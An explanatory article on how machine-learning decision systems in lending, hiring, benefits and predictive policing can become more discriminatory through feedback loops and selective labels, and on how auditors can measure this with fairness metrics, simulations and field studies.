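# How machine-learning systems in use can become more discriminatory, and how to audit them in operation

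## Disparity, discrimination and feedback

Banks, employers, courts, public agencies and online platforms use machine-learning systems to help make decisions about people. Such a system finds statistical patterns in records of past cases and uses them to score new ones, for example by how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, a defendant to reoffend or a user to click. A person or a fixed rule then turns the score into a decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that researchers have traditionally checked fairness between groups only once, on a fixed dataset. But circumstances change, operators adjust their systems, and a system's own decisions affect which data it receives next. A system that looked acceptable at launch can therefore later treat groups more or less equally. Finding out which requires an audit in operation, meaning a repeated or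 continuous examination of the system's real decisions and their effects while it is in use.

### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause. Discrimination is narrower and takes two forms. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex, race or age, as when a lender's model subtracts points from an applicant's score because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A lender that rejects all part-time workers will probably reject more women than men, and whether that is discrimination depends on the lender's reasons and on whether a less harmful rule would have achieved the same purpose.

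US lawyers call the two forms disparate treatment and disparate impact. Employers use a statistical method called "adverse-impact analysis" to measure whether outcomes differ across groups, as the National Law Review explains. The results do not by themselves prove discrimination, but an auditor can use them to decide where to start asking for reasons.

The best-known measure is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. It uses the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group, and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule's legal status is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as interpreted and applied by the Equal Employment Opportunity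 Commission (EEOC), which enforces them. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio will remain in use even if the guidelines are withdrawn because, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes, it has become a general convention in fairness research.

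### Three measures that disagree

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for investigation. The numbers below are invented. Each group has 1,000 claimants, and "faulty" means the claim actually contains an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Faulty claims, not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Correct claims, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Correct claims, not flagged | 720 | 860 |
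| Share left alone (the favourable decision) | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 40 of 900 = 4.4% |
| False discovery rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 40 of 100 = 40% |

The selection-rate ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, so the agency passes the four-fifths test. But group A gets twice as many flags as group B, so the disparity looks mild or severe depending on whether the ratio compares non-flags or flags. The false positive rate, which is the share flagged among claimants who should not be flagged, is more than twice as high in group A as in group B. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, is the same in both groups, so an investigator has no reason to trust flags on one group less than flags on the other.

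A better engineer could not simply tidy this up. The groups differ in their base rate, the share of claims that really are faulty: 20 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the base rate ties the error measures together. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, and FNR for the false negative rate, which is the share of faulty claims that the model misses. Then

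FPR = p/(1−p) × FDR/(1−FDR) × (1−FNR).

Out of every 1,000 people, the model correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1−FNR). Multiplying this by FDR/(1−FDR) gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the 1,000 × (1−p) people with correct claims gives the false positive rate. In the table, FDR and FNR are both 40 per cent for each group, but p/(1−p) is 0.25 for A and 0.11 for B, so the false positive rates have to differ in the same proportion. If the agency raised group B's false positive rate to 10 per cent to match group A's, while catching the same 60 faulty claims, it would flag 90 correct claims in group B instead of 40. Group B's false discovery rate would then rise to 60 per cent.

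This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the system had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct, because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With that gap, an imperfect score could not have both equally reliable high-risk labels and equal error rates for the two groups.

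Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result for scores that are probabilities. They required that a score of 0.7 mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending in each group, that the average score among people who will reoffend be the same in each group, and that the average score among people who won't reoffend also be the same in each group. All three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the score is computed, so it applies to human judges as well as algorithms. Smola and Smola (2026) go further in *The Pokémon Theorem*, showing that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning of the score.

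A system can have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups and still be useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose two applicant groups repay their mortgages at rates of 33 and 10 per cent. The bank shortlists 30 per cent of each group, and within each group this includes 30 per cent of those who will repay and 30 per cent of those who won't. Both kinds of rate are equal across the groups, but the bank identifies those who will repay no better than it would by choosing at random.

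Exact equality is a severe demand, though, and auditors seldom need it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers who accepted small disparities found many models that came close to equality on several conflicting measures at once. How close a model can come depends on the base rates. Smola and Smola show that the further apart these are, the more fairness one must give up for the same predictive power. Auditors therefore have to name their measure in advance and say whose complaint it addresses. The false positive rate is relevant to the wrongly flagged claimant, while the false discovery rate is more relevant to the investigator. Bargh and colleagues point out that the selection-rate ratio can be calculated without knowing who was really at fault, which explains much of its popularity with regulators.

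That last point complicates the other two. The invented table lists every faulty claim, but a real agency knows only about the faulty claims that somebody investigated. Its recorded base rates therefore depend partly on its own earlier decisions, which creates feedback.

### Once round the cycle

The agency's cycle starts with several years of claims data, which record what each claimant declared and, where an investigator checked, what the investigator found. The provider, the organisation that builds the system, uses these data to train a model that estimates the probability of error in each new claim. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people (here the agency), turns the probability into a decision, usually with a threshold. An investigator may follow the model's recommendation or override it, meaning depart from it, and a claimant may send more papers, appeal or give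 up. The agency then records whether there was an error, mostly for the claims that somebody checked. The last step is updating, in which the provider retrains or adjusts the model on data gathered during its use, so the next round starts from records that the previous round helped to produce.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from or the people it later judges. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five kinds according to which part of the cycle the decision alters.

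- In a sampling loop it alters who turns up. Voice assistants that misunderstand foreign accents lose those speakers as users, and the next model then trains on even fewer of them.
- In an individual loop it alters the person. A news service that keeps recommending one view of a political issue can shift what the reader thinks.
- In a feature loop it alters what the system can observe about the person, even if the person stays the same. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score, and someone refused the loan has no such chance to improve theirs.
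- In a model loop (they write "ML model feedback loop") it alters which cases enter the training data. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them. Such selective labels, outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain decision, also arise in lending, and predictive policing has a version in which police record crime only where they patrol.
- In an outcome loop it alters the result that the system was trying to predict. A lender charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, the higher payments make default likelier, and the default goes into the next training set as if it confirmed the score.

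All five types of feedback loop can occur at once in lending. They can also be hard to tell apart. A pupil who takes coaching for an entrance exam may have become a better student (individual loop) or only a better test-taker (feature loop), and Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often do not distinguish the two.

A feedback loop may widen a disparity, leave it in place or close it. The same researchers simulated a platform that recommended a single item to 1,000 invented users in two groups. In one run, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to the groups already there. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but each round of recommendations brought in accurate information and the error disappeared. These are toy models, and each result follows from rules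 that the researchers wrote in, but they do show that a feedback loop can either widen a disparity or close it.

### The arithmetic of growth and decay

A single line of algebra covers the simplest cases. Let g be the gap between two groups on some measure, in percentage points, and suppose that each update changes it by the rule

g(next) = a·g + b.

Here a is the factor by which the loop multiplies the present gap each round, and b is the amount each round adds regardless of the gap's size. If a is above 1 and b is zero or positive, any existing gap grows every round, by increasing amounts. If a is between 0 and 1, the gap settles at b/(1−a), whatever its starting size.

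A modest difference in a, which sets how much of the gap each update passes on, can have a large effect over many updates. If b = 0 and the gap starts at 2 points, ten updates with a = 1.1 multiply it by about 2.6, to 5.2 points. With a = 0.8, ten updates shrink it to 0.2 points.

A growing gap does not prove that there is a runaway loop, however. If a stays at 0.8 but b is 1, every round adds a new point of disparity from some source. The gap then climbs from 2 points towards a ceiling of 1/(1−0.8) = 5, and after ten updates it stands at 4.7. An auditor who compared only the first and last readings could hardly tell this from the runaway case, which reaches 5.2. The readings in between would show the difference, because the tenth update adds about half a point in the runaway case and less than a tenth of a point in the other.

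This is an illustration, not a model fitted to any real system. Real values of a and b would drift over time, and a gap between two percentages cannot grow indefinitely. Pagan and colleagues point out that self-reinforcing feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems like this one. In nonlinear systems, limits of that sort can stabilise it.

### Three causes of a changing disparity

Feedback is only one reason a gap between groups may change. A second is change in the outside world, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis, which alters who applies and how their cases turn out. The third is a change by the operator, who may lower the threshold because the agency has hired more investigators, add a new data source, or extend the system to another city. Researchers use the term "fairness drift" for a change over time in the gap between groups on a chosen measure, whatever the cause.

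The benefits table shows how much disparity measures can change without any feedback. Suppose the model stays fixed while simpler forms cut group A's share of faulty claims from 20 to 10 per cent. The model still catches 60 per cent of the group's faulty claims and flags 10 per cent of its correct ones, so it now produces 60 right flags and 90 wrong ones. Group A's false discovery rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while group B's stays at 40. However, the selection-rate ratio improves from 0.89 to 0.94, and the false positive rates don't change. Whether the system has become less fair therefore depends on the measure.

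Retraining does not by itself create a loop. If the agency updated its model every month on claims it had picked for investigation by lottery, the system's decisions would not influence which cases entered the data, so there would be no model loop. A system that is never updated cannot learn from its own decisions, but its disparities can still change with the outside world or with the operator's choices, and it can still affect what people do later. Claimants it wrongly flags may stop claiming, and borrowers it refuses may have a thinner credit history when they next apply.

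## Predictive policing and crime recorded only where patrols go

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Most research on its feedback concerns forecasts about places. The software divides a city into small squares, scores each one for the coming shift, and marks the highest-scoring squares on a map for patrol officers. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was among the first companies to sell such software in the United States. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost sixty US cities used it by 2015.

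Past records determine where patrols go, officers on patrol discover incidents there, and those incidents become records for the next forecast. Streets without patrols add no records in this way, however much crime happens on them. This is the model loop described earlier, and the records it produces are selective labels.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the patrol, and they are a small minority overall. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of reports from victims or witnesses at about 80 per cent and the share from police on the scene at about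 6 per cent. But the mix varies by offence, because a burgled household usually has a reason to call the police and people trading drugs do not.

### Drug records in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the study that made the loop widely known, used drug crime as its test case. It compared police records with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. The estimate combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the demographics of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

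Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, the algorithm gives each square a steady background rate of crime and adds a boost after every recorded incident that fades over time. It uses no data on race. It would still have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

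That disparity came from the old records alone, without feedback. To simulate feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra incidents back in. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for the rest of the city then kept growing.

The 20 per cent was an assumption, and no police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021), an investigative technology newsroom, points out that the study did not use predictions from an actual deployment, and that independent reviews are scarce because the companies have not released their raw data. PredPol responded in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That defence is fair, but in making it PredPol also concedes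 that the choice of records matters.

### A police district as an urn

Ensign and colleagues asked whether the loop would cause trouble even if officers were perfectly even-handed. They modelled one officer and two areas, A and B, using an urn that holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area it represents, so each area's chance of being patrolled equals its share of the records. If the officer discovers an incident on patrol, they add another ball of that area's colour to the urn.

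The model makes assumptions favourable to the police, namely that an officer in either area discovers crime at its true rate and that nobody targets anyone unfairly. The aim is to learn those rates, so that an area with 60 per cent of the crime gets 60 per cent of the patrols.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime. The system is then a Pólya urn, a classic probability model, and the long-run share of patrols going to A is a random draw from a Beta distribution fixed by the starting records. If A starts with m records and B with n, the probability density of ending at share s is proportional to s^(m−1) × (1−s)^(n−1). With one record each, that density is flat, so A is as likely to end up with 5 per cent of the patrols as with 95 per cent or any other share, although the areas are identical. A larger archive makes the final share more predictable but no more accurate. With 609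 records for one area and 379 for the other, the first area's share settles within a point or two of 62 per cent, when the correct share is 50 per cent. The system cannot correct itself because, when crime rates are equal, each area's share of discovered crime matches its share of patrols.

Now let crime differ slightly, so that a patrol finds an incident on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Write x for B's share of the patrols, and cA and cB for the two crime rates. On average,

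B's share of new records = cB·x / (cB·x + cA·(1−x)).

B has 52.4 per cent of the crime, so x should settle at 52.4 per cent. But at that value, the formula gives B 54.8 per cent of the new records, because B has both more patrols and more crime per patrol. The new records raise x, and the same happens at every value below 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues proved that patrols end up entirely in B with probability 1.

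### How long the runaway takes

That result describes a limit, and a limit can be a very long way off. The urn's own rules allow an estimate. If nA and nB are the numbers of records and N is their total, A's records grow by a fraction cA/N a day on average, and B's by cB/N. Ignoring luck, it follows that

nB/nB(start) = (nA/nA(start))^(cB/cA).

With rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the exponent is 1.1, so B's records grow only slightly faster than A's. Here is how the records grow from 100 in each area, with one patrol a day.

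| B's share of patrols | Total records by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,650 | 38 years |
| 60% | about 14,400 | 370 years |
| 90% | about 3.5 trillion | 88 billion years |

A thousand patrols a day would cut the last figure to 88 million years. Over the first few decades, luck in the early draws typically moves the share by three or four points in either direction, about as much as the real difference in crime does. The 10-and-11 example is not a forecast for a police department.

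The busier area's share of patrols grows much faster when the software discards old records. In their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues deleted each record with a probability of 1 per cent a day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and used Lum and Isaac's estimates of actual drug use, which came to 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier area should have received 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 per cent, of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share converged on 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without deletion, but the arithmetic above implies a much slower climb, to about 70 per cent after 1,000 days, compared with more than 90 per cent with deletion.

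Another simulation paired the busiest area, which had 609 records, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use in the random area was 2.36 incidents a day, nearly two-thirds of the busiest area's level. In proportion to that estimate, the busiest area should have received 61.0 per cent of the patrols, but the simulation again sent all of them there.

Ranking areas by score can concentrate patrols even faster. The urn model sends patrols in proportion to the records, whereas PredPol marks a fixed number of top-scoring squares. If there were two areas, one patrol a day, and data only from incidents that patrols discovered, always choosing the higher-scoring area would send the patrol every day to whichever area started with more records, even if it had less crime.

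### When residents' reports count

Reported incidents come in from both areas every day, wherever the officer happens to be, and this holds the runaway back. Let w be the weight that reported incidents carry in the data and 1−w the weight of discovered ones. The patrol share stops moving when it equals the share of new records:

x = cB·(w + (1−w)·x) / [cB·(w + (1−w)·x) + cA·(w + (1−w)·(1−x))].

For the two busiest Oakland areas, with equal weights, this gives the busier one 59.9 per cent of the patrols. That is wrong by about three points, compared with 43 points when using discoveries alone. In the pairing with the random area, it gives about 66 per cent instead of the correct 61.

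How far the loop distorts patrols therefore depends heavily on the source of the records. If residents' reports carry only a tenth of the weight, as might happen with drug offences, the busier area gets 78 per cent of patrols. If crimes discovered by patrols carry just 6 per cent, roughly their share of crime reports overall, it gets 56.9 per cent, and the error almost vanishes. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports cannot remove the feedback entirely, but for burglary or car theft the remaining feedback looks too small to worry about. The calculation assumes that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate.

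### Discarding records to break the loop

To correct for uneven patrols, Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some of the incidents that patrols discover out of the model's data, so that each discovery counts for less in areas officers visit more often. If 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and the rest to area B, the police drop 90 per cent of the incidents patrols discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B.

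Let p be A's share of the patrols. A new record from A requires a patrol there (probability p), a discovery (cA) and a decision to keep it (1−p), so its probability is p(1−p)·cA. For B, the corresponding factors are 1−p, cB and p, which give p(1−p)·cB. The patrol shares cancel in the ratio, so records from A and B accumulate in proportion to their crime rates.

Reported incidents need no such filter. When the data contain both reported and discovered incidents, the researchers discard only discovered ones, and they count reports from the unpatrolled area at full weight. In the urn simulations, the corrected shares appeared to settle at the right values. The method also works on PredPol without access to its internals, because it changes only the input data. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run without the filter, while filtered forecasts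 were still noisy but stayed around the correct share.

When patrols are split 90 to 10 between areas with equal crime, the filter discards 82 per cent of all discoveries. An analyst can avoid this waste by keeping every record and giving less weight to those from more heavily patrolled areas, an idea that auditors also use. Neither approach helps with an area that gets no patrols, because it produces no records. Someone has to send a patrol there deliberately, which is a form of exploration.

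A bigger weakness is the assumption that discovered crime tracks true crime. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, but officers in A stop twice as many people and so find twice as many offences per visit. The filter corrects for how often officers visit but not for how they behave once there, so it would eventually send two-thirds of the patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported incidents do not follow true crime rates, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't.

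### Unequal reporting, and the people who read the numbers

In Colombia, residents report about 43 per cent of crimes in Bogotá and 22 per cent in rural areas, according to survey figures in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026). Within Bogotá, people in the richest districts are twice as likely to report a crime as people in the poorest. Police decisions also affect which crimes are recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* cites research in Kensington which found that police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

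Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated how uneven crime reporting affects forecasts for Bogotá. They generated artificial crimes, removed some according to each district's survey-based reporting rate, and trained forecasting models on the rest. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people report more, which would send too many patrols to some areas and too few to others. The simulation included no patrols and therefore no feedback loop, so a forecast based only on victims' calls can be badly skewed without one. Discarding crimes discovered by patrols would not correct this skew.

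Auditors can look for signs of the problem in the crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flags the unusual ones. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but the researchers say it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

People may not do better than software even when they know the reporting rates. González and colleagues tested captains in Colombia's national police, a rank that includes the station commanders who allocate patrols. Each captain saw the number of crime reports in two invented neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents report in each, and earned money for correctly saying which had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75 per cent reporting rate had 160 crimes, while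 one with 100 reports and a 50 per cent rate had 200. Captains were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime. When they had to adjust for reporting to get the right answer, they were right 41 per cent of the time, which is less than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Over a third of the captains chose not to look at the reporting rates when looking was optional. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not fix this, because the captains who neglected those rates tended to override it. In some rounds the researchers added a feedback loop, so that a captain's prediction for an area made its crime more visible in the next round. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), an earlier draft, reports that when one area also began with higher reporting rates, 37 per cent of 182 captains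 locked themselves into predicting too much crime there. This is a laboratory result with made-up neighbourhoods, but it suggests that having human analysts make the predictions would not by itself remove the loop.

### A simulation with real crime records

Police departments sent patrols to hot spots before they bought forecasting software, so it is often useful to compare the two as ways of using the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares them by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. The study tested PredPol's method and two versions of hot-spot mapping, one based on the past month's crime and one on a longer history. It ran each in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports counted.

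PredPol had the smallest average gap in patrol share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings. But patrol inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under short-history mapping and three under long-history mapping. A department that tested the software for a few weeks might therefore choose the system that would look worse a few years later.

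The direction of the racial gap also depended on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crime records. Unlike in the urn model, the gap did not grow steadily, because real crime patterns changed during the year and sometimes pulled patrols back.

These patrols are still simulated. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as if it were all crime, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumed that police presence does not reduce crime. The urn model also makes this last assumption, which matters a great deal in real policing.

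### What live systems have shown

The best-known field evidence on race comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target squares drawn up by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst. The choice was random, and officers weren't told which map they had. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target squares roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did recorded crime there, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as the paper discloses.

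With more than 5,000 arrests each on analyst days and algorithm days, the trial would probably have detected a shift of about three percentage points in the Black share of all arrests. Inside the target squares, there were only about 170 arrests on analyst days and 330 on algorithm days, so the trial could easily have missed a shift of nearly ten points. In the Southwest division, the Black share of arrests in those squares was 70 per cent on analyst days and 76 per cent on algorithm days, a difference well within the range of chance.

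More importantly, the design could not reveal a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day was later available to both the algorithm and the analyst. Any bias that built up in the records would have affected both sides of the comparison. The forecasts also covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves, and the urn model predicts very little runaway feedback for such crimes. Both sides used targeted patrols, so the trial does not show how either compares with ordinary patrolling. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts used arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

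A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts. In Plainfield, New Jersey, reporters examined 23,631 Geolitica predictions from 2018, all for places that police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that somebody later reported, according to Hackernoon's *it turns out that predictive policing software is pretty terrible at predicting crimes*. Without patrols, deterrence cannot explain the misses, and officers could not have discovered crimes there that would influence later forecasts.

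Jabri's study of a large US jurisdiction comes closest to measuring how patrols affect crime records. In November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software also kept calculating squares the old way, without showing them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers saw with similar squares they would have seen under the old settings.

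Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30 per cent. For these crimes the loop runs the opposite way from the urn, because patrols deter crime, fewer incidents enter the records, and the square's next forecast falls. Calls about gunshots, which also fed the forecast, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, much less than serious crime fell. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000, but that estimate was only marginally significant.

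The racial effects were less reassuring than those in Los Angeles. Arrests for serious violent crime in and around the targeted squares fell for white people, with no comparable fall for Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted disproportionately towards Black people. The study has no data on where officers went, and it did not follow the forecasts over repeated updates. The forecast in this jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents, so the extra ones could not lead to further patrols. If the police had added them to the forecast, as they added the two kinds of burglary, the records from each patrol would have tended to justify more patrols.

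## Lending, hiring and outcomes known only for people accepted

Lenders and employers face selective labels in a purer form than the police do. Police learn of many crimes from residents' reports, without sending a patrol, but lenders and employers have no similar source of information about the people they reject.

### An error that no loan will correct

Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants, A and B, and 80 per cent of each group would repay. The lender lends to a group only if its model estimates the repayment rate at 70 per cent or more. The estimate is correct for A but is 60 per cent for B, so the lender makes no loans to B. Next year's data then contain no new loans to B, and the estimate can stay at 60 per cent indefinitely, even when the model is updated. The error doesn't show up in the accounts either, because 80 per cent of borrowers repay, as the model predicted.

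An overestimate corrects itself. Suppose that only 60 per cent of a third group, C, would repay, but the model estimates 80 per cent from 100 past loans. The lender lends to C, 40 in every 100 new borrowers default, and after about 100 more loans the estimate has fallen to the cut-off. The lender also loses money, which gives it a reason to notice the mistake. An underestimate lasts only if it puts the group below the cut-off. Had the model put B at 75 per cent, the lender would have kept lending and the estimate would have risen towards 80.

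Small groups are more likely to fall into this trap, even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose the lender starts with fair records of 200 past loans to group A and 20 to group B. Through bad luck alone, B's recorded repayment rate has about a 9 per cent chance of being below 70 per cent. For A, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

Real models score individuals, using features that both groups share, so they rarely shut out a whole group. Some members of B will clear the cut-off, and the model can learn something about B from A. But if the model scores a type of applicant too low, such as people with short credit histories, it can still keep rejecting them, and the lender never sees the outcomes that would reveal the error. If that type is more common in a protected group, the error affects a larger share of that group.

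Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that updating a model on the outcomes of accepted applicants can make it badly wrong. In their example, every applicant would repay, and 90 per cent are of one type and 10 per cent of another. The model has a single adjustable number. Raising it above zero makes the model more confident that the rare type will repay and less confident, by the same amount, that the common type will. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero, and it would accept all applicants. At any higher setting, the lender accepts only the rare type and sees all of them repay, so the next update pushes the number to its maximum. The lender then refuses, with great confidence, the 90 per cent of applicants who are of the common type, even though all of them would have repaid.

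The applicants in this example never change their behaviour, so the missing outcomes cause all the harm. The example is contrived, because the model cannot represent the fact that everyone repays, and a more flexible model might avoid the problem. But it does show that there is no general guarantee that updating on accepted applicants leads to the right model.

### Good results among the people accepted

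An auditor who looks only at accepted applicants can miss discrimination entirely. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a disparity of zero among accepted people does not imply a disparity of zero among all applicants. Equality of opportunity, a popular measure, compares the share of creditworthy people in each group who get a loan. Among people who got a loan, that share is 100 per cent in every group, so the gap is always zero, however the lender treats the applicants it rejects.

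The lender could instead use a second model to predict how the refused applicants would have done, and then calculate the disparity for everyone. This brings in a new error. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e the average error of the predictions for those refused people. For the difference in repayment rates between B and A,

estimated gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A).

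Suppose groups A and B are equally creditworthy, and a lender refuses 20 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. In both groups, it predicts a repayment rate for refused people that is 10 percentage points too low. Its estimate of the overall repayment rate is therefore 2 points too low for A and 6 points too low for B. The lender sees a 4-point gap that does not exist, although its predictions for refused people were equally wrong in both groups.

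### A game in which researchers knew every outcome

To study the effects of selective labels, researchers need a setting where they know what the refused people would have done. *The Terminator of Social Welfare?* (Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues, 2020) uses a trust game that first-year economics students at a German university played online between 2016 and 2019. Each player starts with 10 units of money. The first player either keeps the money or hands it over, the second player then makes the same choice, and the researchers double whatever changes hands. If both hand over their money, each ends up with 20. If only the first player does, the first ends up with nothing and the second with 30. The first player is in much the same position as a lender, and trusting pays if the chance of getting something back is above 50 per cent.

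Each student also stated what they would do as the second player in response to either choice by the first. The researchers therefore knew how every student would have responded to trust, including those a model rejected. After cleaning, the data covered 1,051 students. The researchers trained a model on three-quarters of these students to predict who would reciprocate, using 16 facts about each, such as gender, risk aversion and personality scores. The model then made the first player's decisions in games with the remaining students.

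In fact, 75 per cent of the women would reciprocate, compared with 69 per cent of the men. The researchers created a bias against women by lowering the share of reciprocating women in the training data from half to none in steps, while keeping the number of examples the same.

| | Least biased model | Most biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the training data who reciprocated | 50% | 0% |
| Average predicted chance that a woman reciprocates | 69% | 3% |
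| Of the people trusted, share who reciprocated | 72% | 71% |
| Of the people who would reciprocate, share trusted | 69% | 30% |

A real operator can calculate precision (the third row), but it is almost the same for the two models because the biased system trusted almost nobody but men, and it judged men about as well as before. The harm shows up in recall (the fourth row), which a real operator cannot calculate. The most biased system trusted 1.5 per cent of the women who would have reciprocated, compared with 60 per cent of such men.

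Both models were weak, however. Of the people the least biased one did not trust, 71 per cent would have reciprocated, almost the same share as among those it trusted. It made the right choice in 58 per cent of games, compared with 50 per cent for the students, but mostly because it trusted more often. Trusting everyone would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. A bank's model ought to separate good risks from bad ones better than this, so the size of the losses in the game is a poor guide to losses in lending. Lending has the same blind spot, though, because precision leaves out everyone refused, however good the model is.

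An auditor could also have detected the bias at once from the selection-rate ratio, without any outcome data, because the most biased system trusted only about 1 per cent of women. But the ratio cannot establish whether the refusals were justified, and a bank accused of discrimination will say that they were.

### How updating repaired part of the bias

Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues then ran 100 rounds of the game, updating the system after each with data on the people it had trusted and what they did. They tracked the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's actual behaviour. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for predictions that are always certain and wrong.

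For the most biased model, the error on women fell from 0.70 to 0.17 after 50 rounds. The error on men also fell, from 0.37 to 0.04, so the gap narrowed from 0.33 to 0.13. A less biased model was trained on data in which 20 per cent of the women reciprocated. Its error fell from 0.43 to 0.04 for women and from 0.30 to 0.04 for men.

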